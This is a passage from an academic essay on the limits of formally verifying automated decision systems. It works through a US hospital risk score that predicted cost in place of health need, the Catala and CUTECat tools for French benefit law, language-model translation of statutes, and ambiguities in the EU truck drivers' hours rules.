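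Neither method includes a step for consulting defendants. Adding one to Winikoff's procedure would be simple, since a former detainee or a public defender can answer "How could this go wrong?" without knowing formal logic. They might well answer that the county should not score people at all. Neither method provides a way to use that answer, because both start from a system that someone has already decided to build.

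## A health-care risk score: a sound property about the wrong quantity

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute disagreed about which rates should be equal, but both measured them against the same outcome, a new arrest. The choice of outcome was the problem with a risk score that many American hospitals use. Hospitals used the score to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the software predicted how much their care would cost.

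Health systems use the score to help choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They rely on software because places are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of one of the most widely used tools, in *Science*. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the software's inputs and scores, knew what quantity it predicted, and could look up the patients' later health.

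### Equal scores, unequal health

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict total spending on the patient's care in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

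Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but at the threshold for automatic selection Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

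The gap arises because the health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on practical barriers, such as transport and child care, and on Black patients' relationships with doctors. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

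To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

### The property the software satisfied

Suppose the hospital had asked for a proof of fairness before buying the software. A natural property would have been calibration, applied to cost. Write $S$ for the score, $R$ for the patient's group (b or w) and $C$ for her cost in the following year, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for an average. The property requires, for every score $s$,

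$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid S = s, R = b] = \mathbb{E}[C \mid S = s, R = w].$$

The population model would have to link claims records and race to later costs. The costs in the table differ by 3 and 4 percent, so they would pass with a tolerance of 5 percent. The hospital might also have asked for a proof that two patients with identical claims get the same score whatever their race. This is easy to prove because the software does not use race.

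Both properties can hold while sicker patients miss out. Suppose hospitals spend 2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and 1,600 on Black patients, and a score predicts each patient's cost exactly. Everyone with a score of 8,000 then costs 8,000, so the cost property holds. But the white patients with that score have four conditions and the Black patients have five. If places go to patients with scores of 10,000 or more, a white patient with five conditions gets a place, but a Black patient with six conditions and a score of 9,600 does not.

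More accurate cost predictions would not close the gap, which remains even when the prediction is perfect. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". The COMPAS dispute is different, because a score that made no mistakes would satisfy both sides.

### The property patients would have wanted

A patient who needs the programme wants an assurance that healthier people will not get places ahead of her. The group version of that demand looks almost the same as the cost property, with $H$, for health need, in place of $C$:

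$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid S = s, R = b] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid S = s, R = w].$$

In the example above, a score can satisfy both properties only for patients with no conditions. A verifier could detect that conflict only after somebody supplied $H$, because the software has no variable for next year's need. It does have last year's diagnosis codes, but those record what doctors found in the people who came to see them.

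Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives a general account of this difficulty. A requirement is a condition on the world, while a specification may refer only to the events and states that the world shares with the machine. To derive a specification from a requirement, engineers need assumptions about how the world behaves. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The requirement is easy to write in logic, but no program can meet it with ordinary lift equipment, which can't detect who pressed the button or who got out.

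The care programme's requirement is that the sickest patients get the places, and the specification is that the software ranks patients by expected cost. The two are connected by the assumption that higher expected cost means greater need, whoever the patient is. The software met its specification, but the assumption was false. De Moura argues that a failed proof can expose a hidden assumption, but a proof of the cost property would not have exposed this one, because it would have succeeded without using it.

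Need is itself a substitute for benefit. The programme should help the people who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest need. Nobody can observe the benefit directly, because that would require seeing the same patient's year both with and without the programme. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls such quantities unobservable constructs, which people have to infer from things they can observe. Its other examples include teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending.

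This problem arises when a property refers to a fact about a person, so not every property has it. It can affect written rules as well as learned models. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefit that measured monthly income over a rolling one-month period. If a claimant's employer paid her £1,000 on both 30 March and 29 April, the system could count £2,000 as one month's wage and cut her benefit. A proof about the program would still hold, as it would with the clerk who enters a year's earnings as a month's.

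A population model can assume how an unrecorded quantity relates to the recorded ones, but nobody can check that assumption against the records.

### Choosing what to measure is a choice of policy

In a letter of 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to show that the software was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). That was true, but it did not address the regulators' complaint that the software underestimated Black patients' health needs.

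Predicting cost was not an absurd choice. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme exists partly to save money. But they add that such programmes don't reduce costs overall, and mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital. They trained three new models on the same patients, each to predict a different quantity, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

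| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of the three, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. The choice depends on what the programme is for, which the people who run it, pay for it and need it should decide. A developer who picks total cost because the insurer already records it makes that decision for them, perhaps without noticing.

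Researchers discussed this kind of choice at a November 2024 workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, which had 78 participants from universities, government and industry. According to *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), participants observed that decisions about measurement often contain policy and moral judgments, which then look like objective parts of the algorithm. An organisation ends up prioritising whatever it measures, even if nobody intended that. The report concludes that "measurement becomes a form of governance" and can take questions out of democratic debate. People can ask a court to decide what a law means, but there is no "code court" to rule on whether a program implements a policy correctly.

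The report records what experienced people said without testing their claims, but the care programme fits its description closely. Participants also warned of "measurement creep", in which organisations reuse a measurement for purposes its makers never intended. The hospital's use of the score would be an example if the software was designed only to predict cost, as the company said. However, Obermeyer and colleagues say its stated goal was to predict complex health needs.

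Formal methods could make such choices easier to see. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) argues that a computer model forces somebody to name the outcome it predicts, which gives the public something definite to contest. Anyone who reads the cost property can ask why it uses $C$. But visibility was not enough here. The Society of Actuaries had openly compared ten widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) adds that calling a system "fair" under a narrow definition can make inequality worse, because the label makes unequal results look acceptable. A certificate for the cost property could have had the same effect.

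### When a better proxy solves the problem

One reply is that developers should find a better proxy and then verify the property for that. In this case, finding a better proxy largely worked. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

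Someone could now write the patients' property with the number of chronic conditions in place of $H$, and a verifier could check it against a population model that includes that number. The remaining excess suggests that the new score would still fail an exact version of this property, so the property would need a tolerance.

The reply works when a closer measure exists or someone can collect it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes quantities that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that people could measure but don't, such as detailed health needs. Even a health measure can have the same fault as the original. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access leave illnesses undiagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, a count of diagnoses understates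 their need, and a score could satisfy the new property but still fail to select some of those who need care. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), which studies predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, found that developers may have no principled way to choose among the available outcomes.

When no good outcome measure is available, a property of the model's inputs may still help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, one using everything available and the other using only current health, without past spending or demographic details. At every programme size, the simpler model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year. Past spending helps predict future spending, but including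 it can make the predictions a worse guide to need.

A property could require that two patients with the same health record get the same score, whatever their past spending. This is the same kind of property as the COMPAS rule about friends' arrests, and a verifier could accept it as a specification without a variable for health need. It would not guarantee that the sickest patients come first, and someone would still need a reason to suspect past spending before writing it.

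### Who can notice

Doctors could not easily notice that the score used the wrong proxy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see a system's alerts one patient at a time and can't judge its calibration across a population. In the hospital's programme, 19.2 percent of enrolled patients were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9 percent. Patients know even less than their doctors, since they don't see other patients' scores or illnesses.

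The manufacturer had the data to find the problem, as its quick replication showed, but it looked only after outsiders asked. The outsiders had found the problem by comparing the scores with health records that the software did not use. A verifier limited to the software's own data would have had no reason to make that comparison.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test that does not require the true outcome. An auditor names one or more acceptable proxies and one quantity the score should not predict, such as race or a different illness. The score passes only if the data show that it predicts every acceptable proxy better than the forbidden quantity. For the care programme, an auditor could have named chronic illness as acceptable and high spending as forbidden. A failure would be inconclusive, but it would give the hospital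 a reason to re-examine what the score predicts. However, an auditor would only know to name spending if she already suspected that the score may predict it.

Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that in July 2024 the state's financial regulator told insurers to assess whether their AI systems unfairly discriminate between "similarly situated individuals", and to look for a less biased alternative if a system affects one group disproportionately. The guidance does not specifically address care programmes. To apply this test to the care score, someone would first have to decide whether patients are similarly situated when their care costs the same or when they are equally ill.

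## French family and housing benefits: taking the property from the law

For software that calculates a public benefit, the obvious property to prove is that it pays what the law grants. A parliament has already decided who should receive how much, so the statute could serve as the specification. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) apply this idea in *Catala* to what they call computational law, which includes taxes, family benefits and pensions. Such laws define their terms precisely enough that officials rarely need judgment to apply them.

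Catala is a programming language for writing these laws as programs. In French administrations, lawyers usually describe the rules in a long document, and programmers write code from that document, often without going back to the statute. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together. The programmer writes the code for each article directly below its text, and the lawyer checks that the two match.

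### A rule with one exception

Section 121 of the US tax code exempts the profit from selling one's home. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the exemption to $250,000. The next paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples who file a joint tax return. Most programmers would write this as

> limit = if the couple qualifies, then 500,000; otherwise 250,000.

This gives the right number, but it puts the exception first and treats the general rule as the remaining case. It also merges two paragraphs of law into one line, so a lawyer can't check them one at a time. Further down, the section grants the higher limit to some widowed people who sell within two years of their spouse's death, so the programmer has to add another condition to the same line. After many such changes, it is hard to tell which paragraph a branch came from.

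In Catala the general rule stays as it is, and the programmer adds the exception where it appears in the law (slightly simplified):

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

This relies on default logic, a logic for conclusions that hold unless something defeats them. In ordinary logic, new facts never undo a proved conclusion. In default logic, one may conclude that a seller's limit is $250,000 and withdraw the conclusion on learning that she belongs to a qualifying couple. Catala's compiler collects the scattered pieces of a definition into a *default term*, which has the form

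$$\langle\, e_1, \ldots, e_n \mid c \to v \,\rangle,$$

where $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the exceptions, $c$ is the condition of the general rule and $v$ is its value. If exactly one exception applies, the term takes that exception's value. If none applies, it takes the value $v$ when $c$ is true and has no value when $c$ is false. If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict, unless the programmer has ranked them. If-then code never reports a conflict, because it takes the first branch that fits. The order in which a programmer happened to write the branches can therefore settle a question that the law left open.

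Merigoux and colleagues proved that the compiler's most delicate step, which turns default terms into ordinary functions, preserves their meaning. No such proof is possible for the translation from legal prose to Catala, because prose has no formal meaning to compare the code with, so people have to check it by reading. To test how well readers can do this, the researchers showed 18 law students the code for part of Section 121, with one comparison sign reversed. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging, since the students had never programmed and were reading foreign tax law, but the other five were ready to certify a wrong program.

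### Family benefits: an error in a public simulator

French family benefits depend mainly on the number of dependent children, the household's income and where it lives. Further rules cover shared custody, children at the age limit and incomes just above a threshold, where the benefit of 300 a month in the first section violated the no-loss property. The rules fill 27 articles of the Social Security Code, plus executive orders. The Catala version has about 1,500 lines, including the legal text.

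Merigoux and colleagues compared its results with those of the official online simulator on some test cases and found no differences. They then read the simulator's source code, which belongs to OpenFisca, an open-source project that encodes French tax and benefit rules in Python. Under article L755-12, the income cap does not apply to one-child families in overseas territories, but OpenFisca applied it to them. The project corrected the error after the researchers reported it.

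The researchers found this error by reading the code closely after they had worked through every article themselves. Comparing outputs had missed it, and no verifier found it. A verifier could have found it by checking whether the two programs compute the same amount for every possible household. This would apply de Moura's suggestion that a plain, slow program can serve as the specification for another.

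The error was in a simulator, not in the software that pays families, but simulators influence who applies. A mother in Guadeloupe may never apply if a simulator wrongly shows that she earns too much. A French government team launched an earlier simulator, Mes Aides, to address unclaimed benefits, according to Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022). More than 30 percent of benefits in France go unclaimed, by an estimate in Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*.

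### Housing benefits: searching for cases with two answers

Housing benefits are a much larger test, with more than 5.5 million recipients, a cost of about €18 billion a year and four different formulas. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, wanted to compare the law with the code that calculates the payments. The national family benefits agency, CNAF, had published the code of its main system, but the researchers found it unreadable. Merigoux (2022), in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, puts CNAF's benefit software at 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. The code of a newer system was secret. So the team wrote its own version in Catala, turning 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours working on it together, and legal research and other tasks took another 120 hours.

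*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that searches for households on which a Catala program crashes, gives no answer or gives conflicting answers. In effect, it checks that every household gets exactly one answer. This is a single-run property, and nobody has to choose it separately for each benefit, because any law that defines an amount should satisfy it.

Their small example is an invented income tax of 20 percent, with a rate of 10 percent for households earning $10,000 or less and 15 percent for households with three or more children. CUTECat runs the program on one household and records each condition that the program tested along the way. It then reverses the last condition and asks a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions, for a household that fits the new list. It repeats this until it has tried every feasible combination. For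 the invented tax, four households are enough:

| Income | Children | What applies | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | Low-income rate, 10% | $0 |
| $0 | 3 | Both exceptions | Conflict |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | General rate, 20% | $2,000 |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | Large-family rate, 15% | $1,500 |

The second household shows a gap in the law, and lawyers have to decide which exception takes priority. The tool can look for round figures, such as $11,000 instead of $10,000.01, to make the results easier for them to check by hand.

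For the rental part of the housing benefits, CUTECat generated 186,390 test households in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one real conflict. One rule covers people who share a flat and another covers people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to someone who shares a rented bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the authorities about it. They considered the case unlikely and never said which rule should apply. If such a tenant claims, the agency will still have to decide how much to pay, if anything, without guidance from the law.

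Since the housing program was mature and had few errors left, Goutagny and colleagues also planted 20 faults in it by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. CUTECat found all 20, taking about half a second each on average. But it would not detect a wrong rate, because the household would still get exactly one answer. To find a wrong rate, someone has to compare the answers with the law. A lawyer who spent one minute on each of the 186,390 households would need about 78 forty-hour weeks.

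The search is also not a complete proof, because CUTECat only partly supports lists and dates, and legal rules about time are hard to express in logic. Some of the households CUTECat generated probably can't exist. For example, some lived overseas in housing zone 3, although all overseas territories appear to be in zone 2.

### Choices that programmers made unannounced

Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani found that some of the programmers' choices show up in the application form. The form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because that makes the calculation easier. It also simplifies the questions about family situation in a way that could confuse applicants. In a borderline case between two housing benefits, the outcome favours the claimant, and possibly no one has noticed.

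The team's article, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, groups such choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". The problem also arises in Poland, where Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace discrepancies between law and code in a system for profiling jobseekers.

A proof that the program follows the statute would show that it calculates the right amount for the answers it receives, but would not cover the programmers' choices about what the form asks. An applicant who misunderstands a simplified question about her family could therefore receive the wrong amount, even though the program calculated correctly from her answers.

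The legal text can also be wrong. One executive order on housing benefits gave an amount of €59.47 as €459, and another omitted a table of figures needed for the calculation. The authorities corrected both in July 2022 after the researchers reported them. Until then, a program using the correct amount would have failed verification against the text, while one using €459 would have passed.

The researchers also interviewed ten officials at the ministries that supervise CNAF. Engineers in the housing ministry, not lawyers, write the housing regulations, and they rewrite any rule that CNAF says it can't implement. To some extent, the regulations therefore describe what the existing software can do. This weakens the case for using them as the specification, since a program may follow a rule only because officials adapted the rule to the program. The ministries cannot see CNAF's code and lack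 the expertise to inspect it. The team built a simulator that explains each step of the calculation, partly to give the ministries more expertise.

### Can language models do the translation?

The housing project took less than two months of one person's work, but laws change every year, so it would help if a language model could produce the code. Researchers have measured how well models do this, but they define success differently. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8 percent of the output was syntactically valid. Syntactically valid code can still misapply the law, and a program containing the €459 error would count as valid.

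*Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reviews similar work on engineering requirements. One tool turned 71 percent of a set of automotive requirements into formal specifications, and another succeeded on 279 of 384 test programs. In the paper's own experiments, an expert in formal methods checked every specification that a model wrote.

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) measured correctness more directly, using US tax forms and their instructions. The best language model reached 66 percent accuracy on its own. They then added a system that checks each cell of a form and has the model repair errors, which raised accuracy to 100 percent on 51 tax returns set aside for testing. The model no longer needed a human translator, but the repairs still relied on answers from tax returns that people had written.

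A newly enacted benefit has no ready list of correct results to test against, which *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the oracle problem. Without such a list, a plausible error can be hard to see. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) gives the example of a model that applies the highest tax rate a person reaches to their whole income. Suppose the rate is 10 percent on the first 10,000 and 20 percent on anything above. Someone earning 15,000 owes 2,000, but the wrong program charges 3,000. The error doesn't appear for incomes up to 10,000, so a reviewer who tries only low incomes will miss it.

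Comparing two taxpayers reveals this error even if nobody knows the correct tax. In the wrong program, a person who earns 10,001 owes about 1,000 more than one who earns 10,000. Programmers call this kind of check a metamorphic test, and it is central to the system proposed in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*. But the reviewer has to know that the law is not meant to create such a jump. The benefit that pays 300 up to a limit and nothing above it does have a jump, so a program without one would be wrong.

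*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) takes another approach, producing several translations and searching for cases on which they disagree. Each disagreement gives a lawyer a specific question. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models that learned from similar texts may share a misreading. People can also disagree about the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a study that applied different interpretations of Italy's electoral law to data from 2022 and found that the choice of interpretation changed who won seats. It also notes that earlier studies often took the administration's own code or an existing calculator as the right answer. A model that reproduces an agency's mistake would do well on such a test.

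Some of these error rates are already out of date. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (November 2025) reported that GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting strategies, but much stronger models have appeared since. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reported that larger models were dramatically better at translating statutes and cases, and suggested that models could eventually convert entire legal systems into logic programs. They may well do so, but somebody would still have to notice the remaining errors, and reviewers may read less carefully once errors become rare. A claimant may be the first to suffer from an error, but she usually sees only her own decision letter. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, makes the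 programmer responsible for capturing both the letter and the intent of the law. If a model writes the code, that responsibility passes to whoever approves it.

### What a faithful program leaves out

A claimant who gets that letter wants reasons as well as the right amount. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) explains that public authorities have a duty to give reasons so that she can understand the decision and contest it. Catala can help because its interpreter can record which passage of law it used at each step. But many agencies use other software, and the explanation in the letter may not match the law.

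*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a framework for checking the explanations agencies give for their decisions. The framework, first released in December 2025, covers CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A language model translates the state's eligibility rules and the agency's explanation into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether the rules, the explanation, the facts of the case and the decision can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of rules involved in the contradiction.

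In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly income from a job and unemployment benefits was $2,678.41, and the framework used a limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule.

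They tested the framework in the same way on 50 cases from a public register of appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The solver classified 97.7 percent correctly but was less reliable at identifying the rule involved. Its F1 score, which is 1 when a system identifies all the right rules and no wrong ones, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

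The reversed cases are easier than the errors a claimant is likely to face. Few agencies would write that someone earns too much and is therefore eligible. A more realistic error is applying the wrong limit or counting income that should be excluded. The San Diego hearing record gives two limits for a household of one, $1,354 and $2,082, depending on the category of household. The man's income exceeded both, but for someone with $1,500 the category would decide the case, and a notice that mentioned only "the limit" would not tell her which one applied. Using the same model to translate both the law and the explanation is also risky, because if it mistranslates a term the same way in both, the solver will find them consistent.

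Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge several limits. Their formulas leave out discretion and vague legal standards, and mistakes in extracting information from a letter carry over into the check. The test used cases that depend on a single rule, while real decisions often involve several. The set of rules the solver returns may not be the only possible one, and no agency has tried the framework in its daily work. They also stress that a contradiction shows a fault in the justification, not that the decision itself was wrong.

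Even a faithful program and a consistent letter do not protect a claimant whose data are wrong. Lighthouse Reports describes French claimants who struggle with complex rules in a system that treats mistakes as deliberate fraud. They might want a guarantee that correcting a figure leads to a recalculation and does not by itself start a fraud investigation. An agency could state this guarantee as a property of its procedures and have a verifier check it, but it would not follow from the benefit formula.

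The law itself can also cause hardship. *Housing benefits: how should they be reformed?*, from the French policy research institute IPP, describes an earlier version of the French rules under which low-income households gained little from returning to part-time work, because rising earnings reduced their housing benefit and their income support at the same time. A program that followed those rules exactly would have reproduced the problem.

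Verifying each benefit separately could also miss a more severe version of this problem. Suppose two benefits each fall by 60 cents for every extra euro earned. Under either benefit alone, a claimant keeps 40 cents of the extra euro, so each program satisfies the no-loss property. If she receives both, she loses €1.20 in benefits for every extra euro she earns and is 20 cents worse off. A verifier could find this if it checked both programs together against the property that total income never falls as earnings rise. Neither statute has to state that property, so a specification taken only from the statutes could leave it out.

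## Truck drivers' hours: an exact rule that is hard to write in logic

The EU's limit on a truck driver's daily driving time takes two sentences, compared with 106 pages for the French housing benefit rules. Article 6(1) of *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006), a law on the hours of truck and bus drivers, begins: "The daily driving time shall not exceed nine hours." The second sentence lets a driver extend this "to at most 10 hours not more than twice during the week". The rule exists to keep exhausted drivers off the road. It involves only hours and weeks, with no judgment about need or risk, so it should be easy to write down and check as a property.

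A tachograph is a device in the cab that records whether the driver is driving, resting or doing other work. Inspectors load the record into a program that looks for infringements. A roadside check should cover that day and the previous 28. Those 28 days contain 40,320 minutes, far too many to assess by eye. Fines therefore depend heavily on what the program reports, so the program is an automated decision system even when an officer issues the fine.

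When the equipment is faulty, the driver may have to prove it. trans.iNFO, a trade news site, describes a Danish owner-driver whose tachograph showed errors at an inspection, although a workshop had earlier found nothing wrong with it. The Danish Transport Agency took the errors as a sign of possible tampering. He won in court, where it emerged that the manufacturer had admitted faults in a series of devices that included his. A poster from the University of Barcelona refers to 22 well-documented cases in which software errors caused tangible damage in this field.

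SGD Süd's *Leitfaden Sozialvorschriften Strasse* (2023), guidance from a German regional authority, warns that German law generally limits driving and other work together to ten hours a day. An employer who deliberately or negligently exceeds that limit commits an offence. A program that checked only Article 6(1) would pass a day with ten hours of driving and one of loading, even though the total exceeds the German limit.

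### A shift that runs from Sunday into Monday

The rule depends on two definitions. A week is "the period of time between 00.00 on Monday and 24.00 on Sunday". Daily driving time is "the total accumulated driving time" from the end of one daily rest to the start of the next, "or between a daily rest period and a weekly rest period". Because a driver's "day" runs from one rest to the next, it can start in one calendar week and end in the following one.

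Suppose a driver ends her daily rest on Sunday and sets off at 18:00. She drives for four and a half hours, takes a 45-minute break, drives for three and a half hours, takes another 45-minute break and drives for two more. She stops at 05:30 on Monday and begins her next daily rest. She has driven for ten hours, so this was an extended day, but Article 6(1) does not settle which week it counts against. At least five readings are possible:

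| The extension counts against | In this example |
|---|---|
| the week in which the shift began | First week |
| the week with more of the driving | First week (5¼ hours against 4¾) |
| the week in which she passed nine hours | Second week (at 04:30 on Monday) |
| the week in which the shift ended | Second week |
| whichever week the driver chooses | Either |

All but one of these readings appear in *Sunday N/Shift and Fixed Working Week / 10hr Drive*, a thread on a British truckers' forum in which a driver asked about this kind of shift. After getting several conflicting answers, he phoned the British vehicle authority, which told him he could choose, and another member advised him to get that answer in writing.

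Whether she pays a fine can depend on the answer. Suppose she also drove for ten hours on the Tuesday and Thursday of the first week, and drives no more than nine hours a day for the rest of the second. If the Sunday shift counts against the first week, she has three extensions in that week and has broken the rule. If it counts against the second, she has two extensions in the first week and one in the second, which is legal. The results are reversed for a colleague who works the same Sunday shift but has his other two ten-hour days in the second week.

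The readings differ in a single variable. Let $n_k$ be the number of extended days that lie entirely within week $k$. Let $b_k$ be 1 if an extended shift runs from week $k$ into the next week, and 0 otherwise. Let $x_k$ be 1 if that shift counts against week $k$, and 0 if it counts against the next week. A driver complies if, for every week,

$$n_k + b_k x_k + b_{k-1}(1 - x_{k-1}) \le 2.$$

A program that goes by the start of the shift sets every $x_k$ to 1, and one that goes by the end sets every $x_k$ to 0. If the driver may choose, her record is legal when at least one set of choices satisfies the condition in every week. Nobody can then judge the first week on its own. If she drives for ten hours on two further days in the second week, no choice satisfies the condition in both weeks, because two weeks allow four extensions and she has used five.

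The legislators did settle the same question for rest. Under Article 8(9), a weekly rest that runs from one week into the next "may be counted in either week, but not in both", and the German guidance leaves the choice to the driver or dispatcher. The German guidance's section on daily driving time repeats the limits of nine and ten hours but does not mention shifts that cross into a new week. The European Commission's *Guidance notes on the implementation of Community rules on driving times* lists 17 notes on how to apply the regulation, but none has a title about this problem. It also states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively.

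In the meantime, software makers decide how to apply the rule. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, observe that different tachograph readers apply different choices "and hence they implement different laws". One product, Police Controller, can either apply a fixed choice or distribute the extensions to minimise the fine. The vendor Eurowag advertises that customers can adjust its infringement analysis for "internal regulations and interpretations".

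Drivers would probably want a guarantee that all inspectors' programs give the same verdict on the same record. Proving each program correct under its own reading of the rule would not establish this, because the property compares two programs. Drivers might also want a guarantee that nobody pays a fine for a record that is legal under some reasonable reading. A verifier could check this too if given a list of such readings, and the option to minimise the fine comes close to guaranteeing this.

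The definitions have other gaps. As Joosten and Montoya García point out, under a literal reading a new driver who has never recorded a rest has no daily driving time. Neither does someone who drives between two weekly rests, so the nine-hour limit does not apply to either of them. The regulation also requires universal time (UTC). If the week ends at midnight UTC, it ends at 02:00 in Madrid in summer.

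### What temporal logic can count

A computer can check a record against a law only if both are written in a form it can process. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, looked for a suitable logic for Regulation 561. They wanted a general checker that takes any law about sequences of activities as input, so that nobody has to write and validate a new program after every reform.

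A driver's record is easy to express formally. Müller and Joosten write it as a string with one letter per minute: d for driving, r for resting and w for other work. The string dddwrr stands for three minutes of driving, one of other work and two of rest.

Temporal logic, which describes the order of events, is an obvious candidate for the law. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the version in which Winikoff wrote the care robot's properties, a formula is true or false at each minute of the record. Besides □ for "always", it has ○ for "in the next minute" and ◇ for "now or at some later minute". The formula

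$$\Box(d \to \Diamond r)$$

requires that a rest follows every minute of driving sooner or later. LTL handles this kind of rule well, but it has no variable in which to keep a count.

Article 6(2) limits driving to 56 hours a week. A program can check this by counting the driving minutes and comparing the total with 3,360. The straightforward LTL formula instead lists every permitted pattern of driving. For a "week" of six minutes with a limit of two, there is one pattern with no driving, six with one minute and 15 with two, so the formula has 22 parts. For a real week of 10,080 minutes, Müller and Joosten calculate that it would have more than $10^{2784}$ parts. A shorter formula might exist, but they cite earlier work that proved lower bounds on the length of LTL formulas for parts of the regulation.

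Monadic second-order logic is more expressive because it can also refer to sets of minutes, such as all the minutes in one driving period. According to the same earlier work, it can express the regulation naturally. A computer can translate each of its sentences into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the record letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. The automaton reads quickly but may be enormous. No tower of 2s of fixed height, such as $2^k$ or $2^{2^k}$, bounds its size for every sentence of length $k$.

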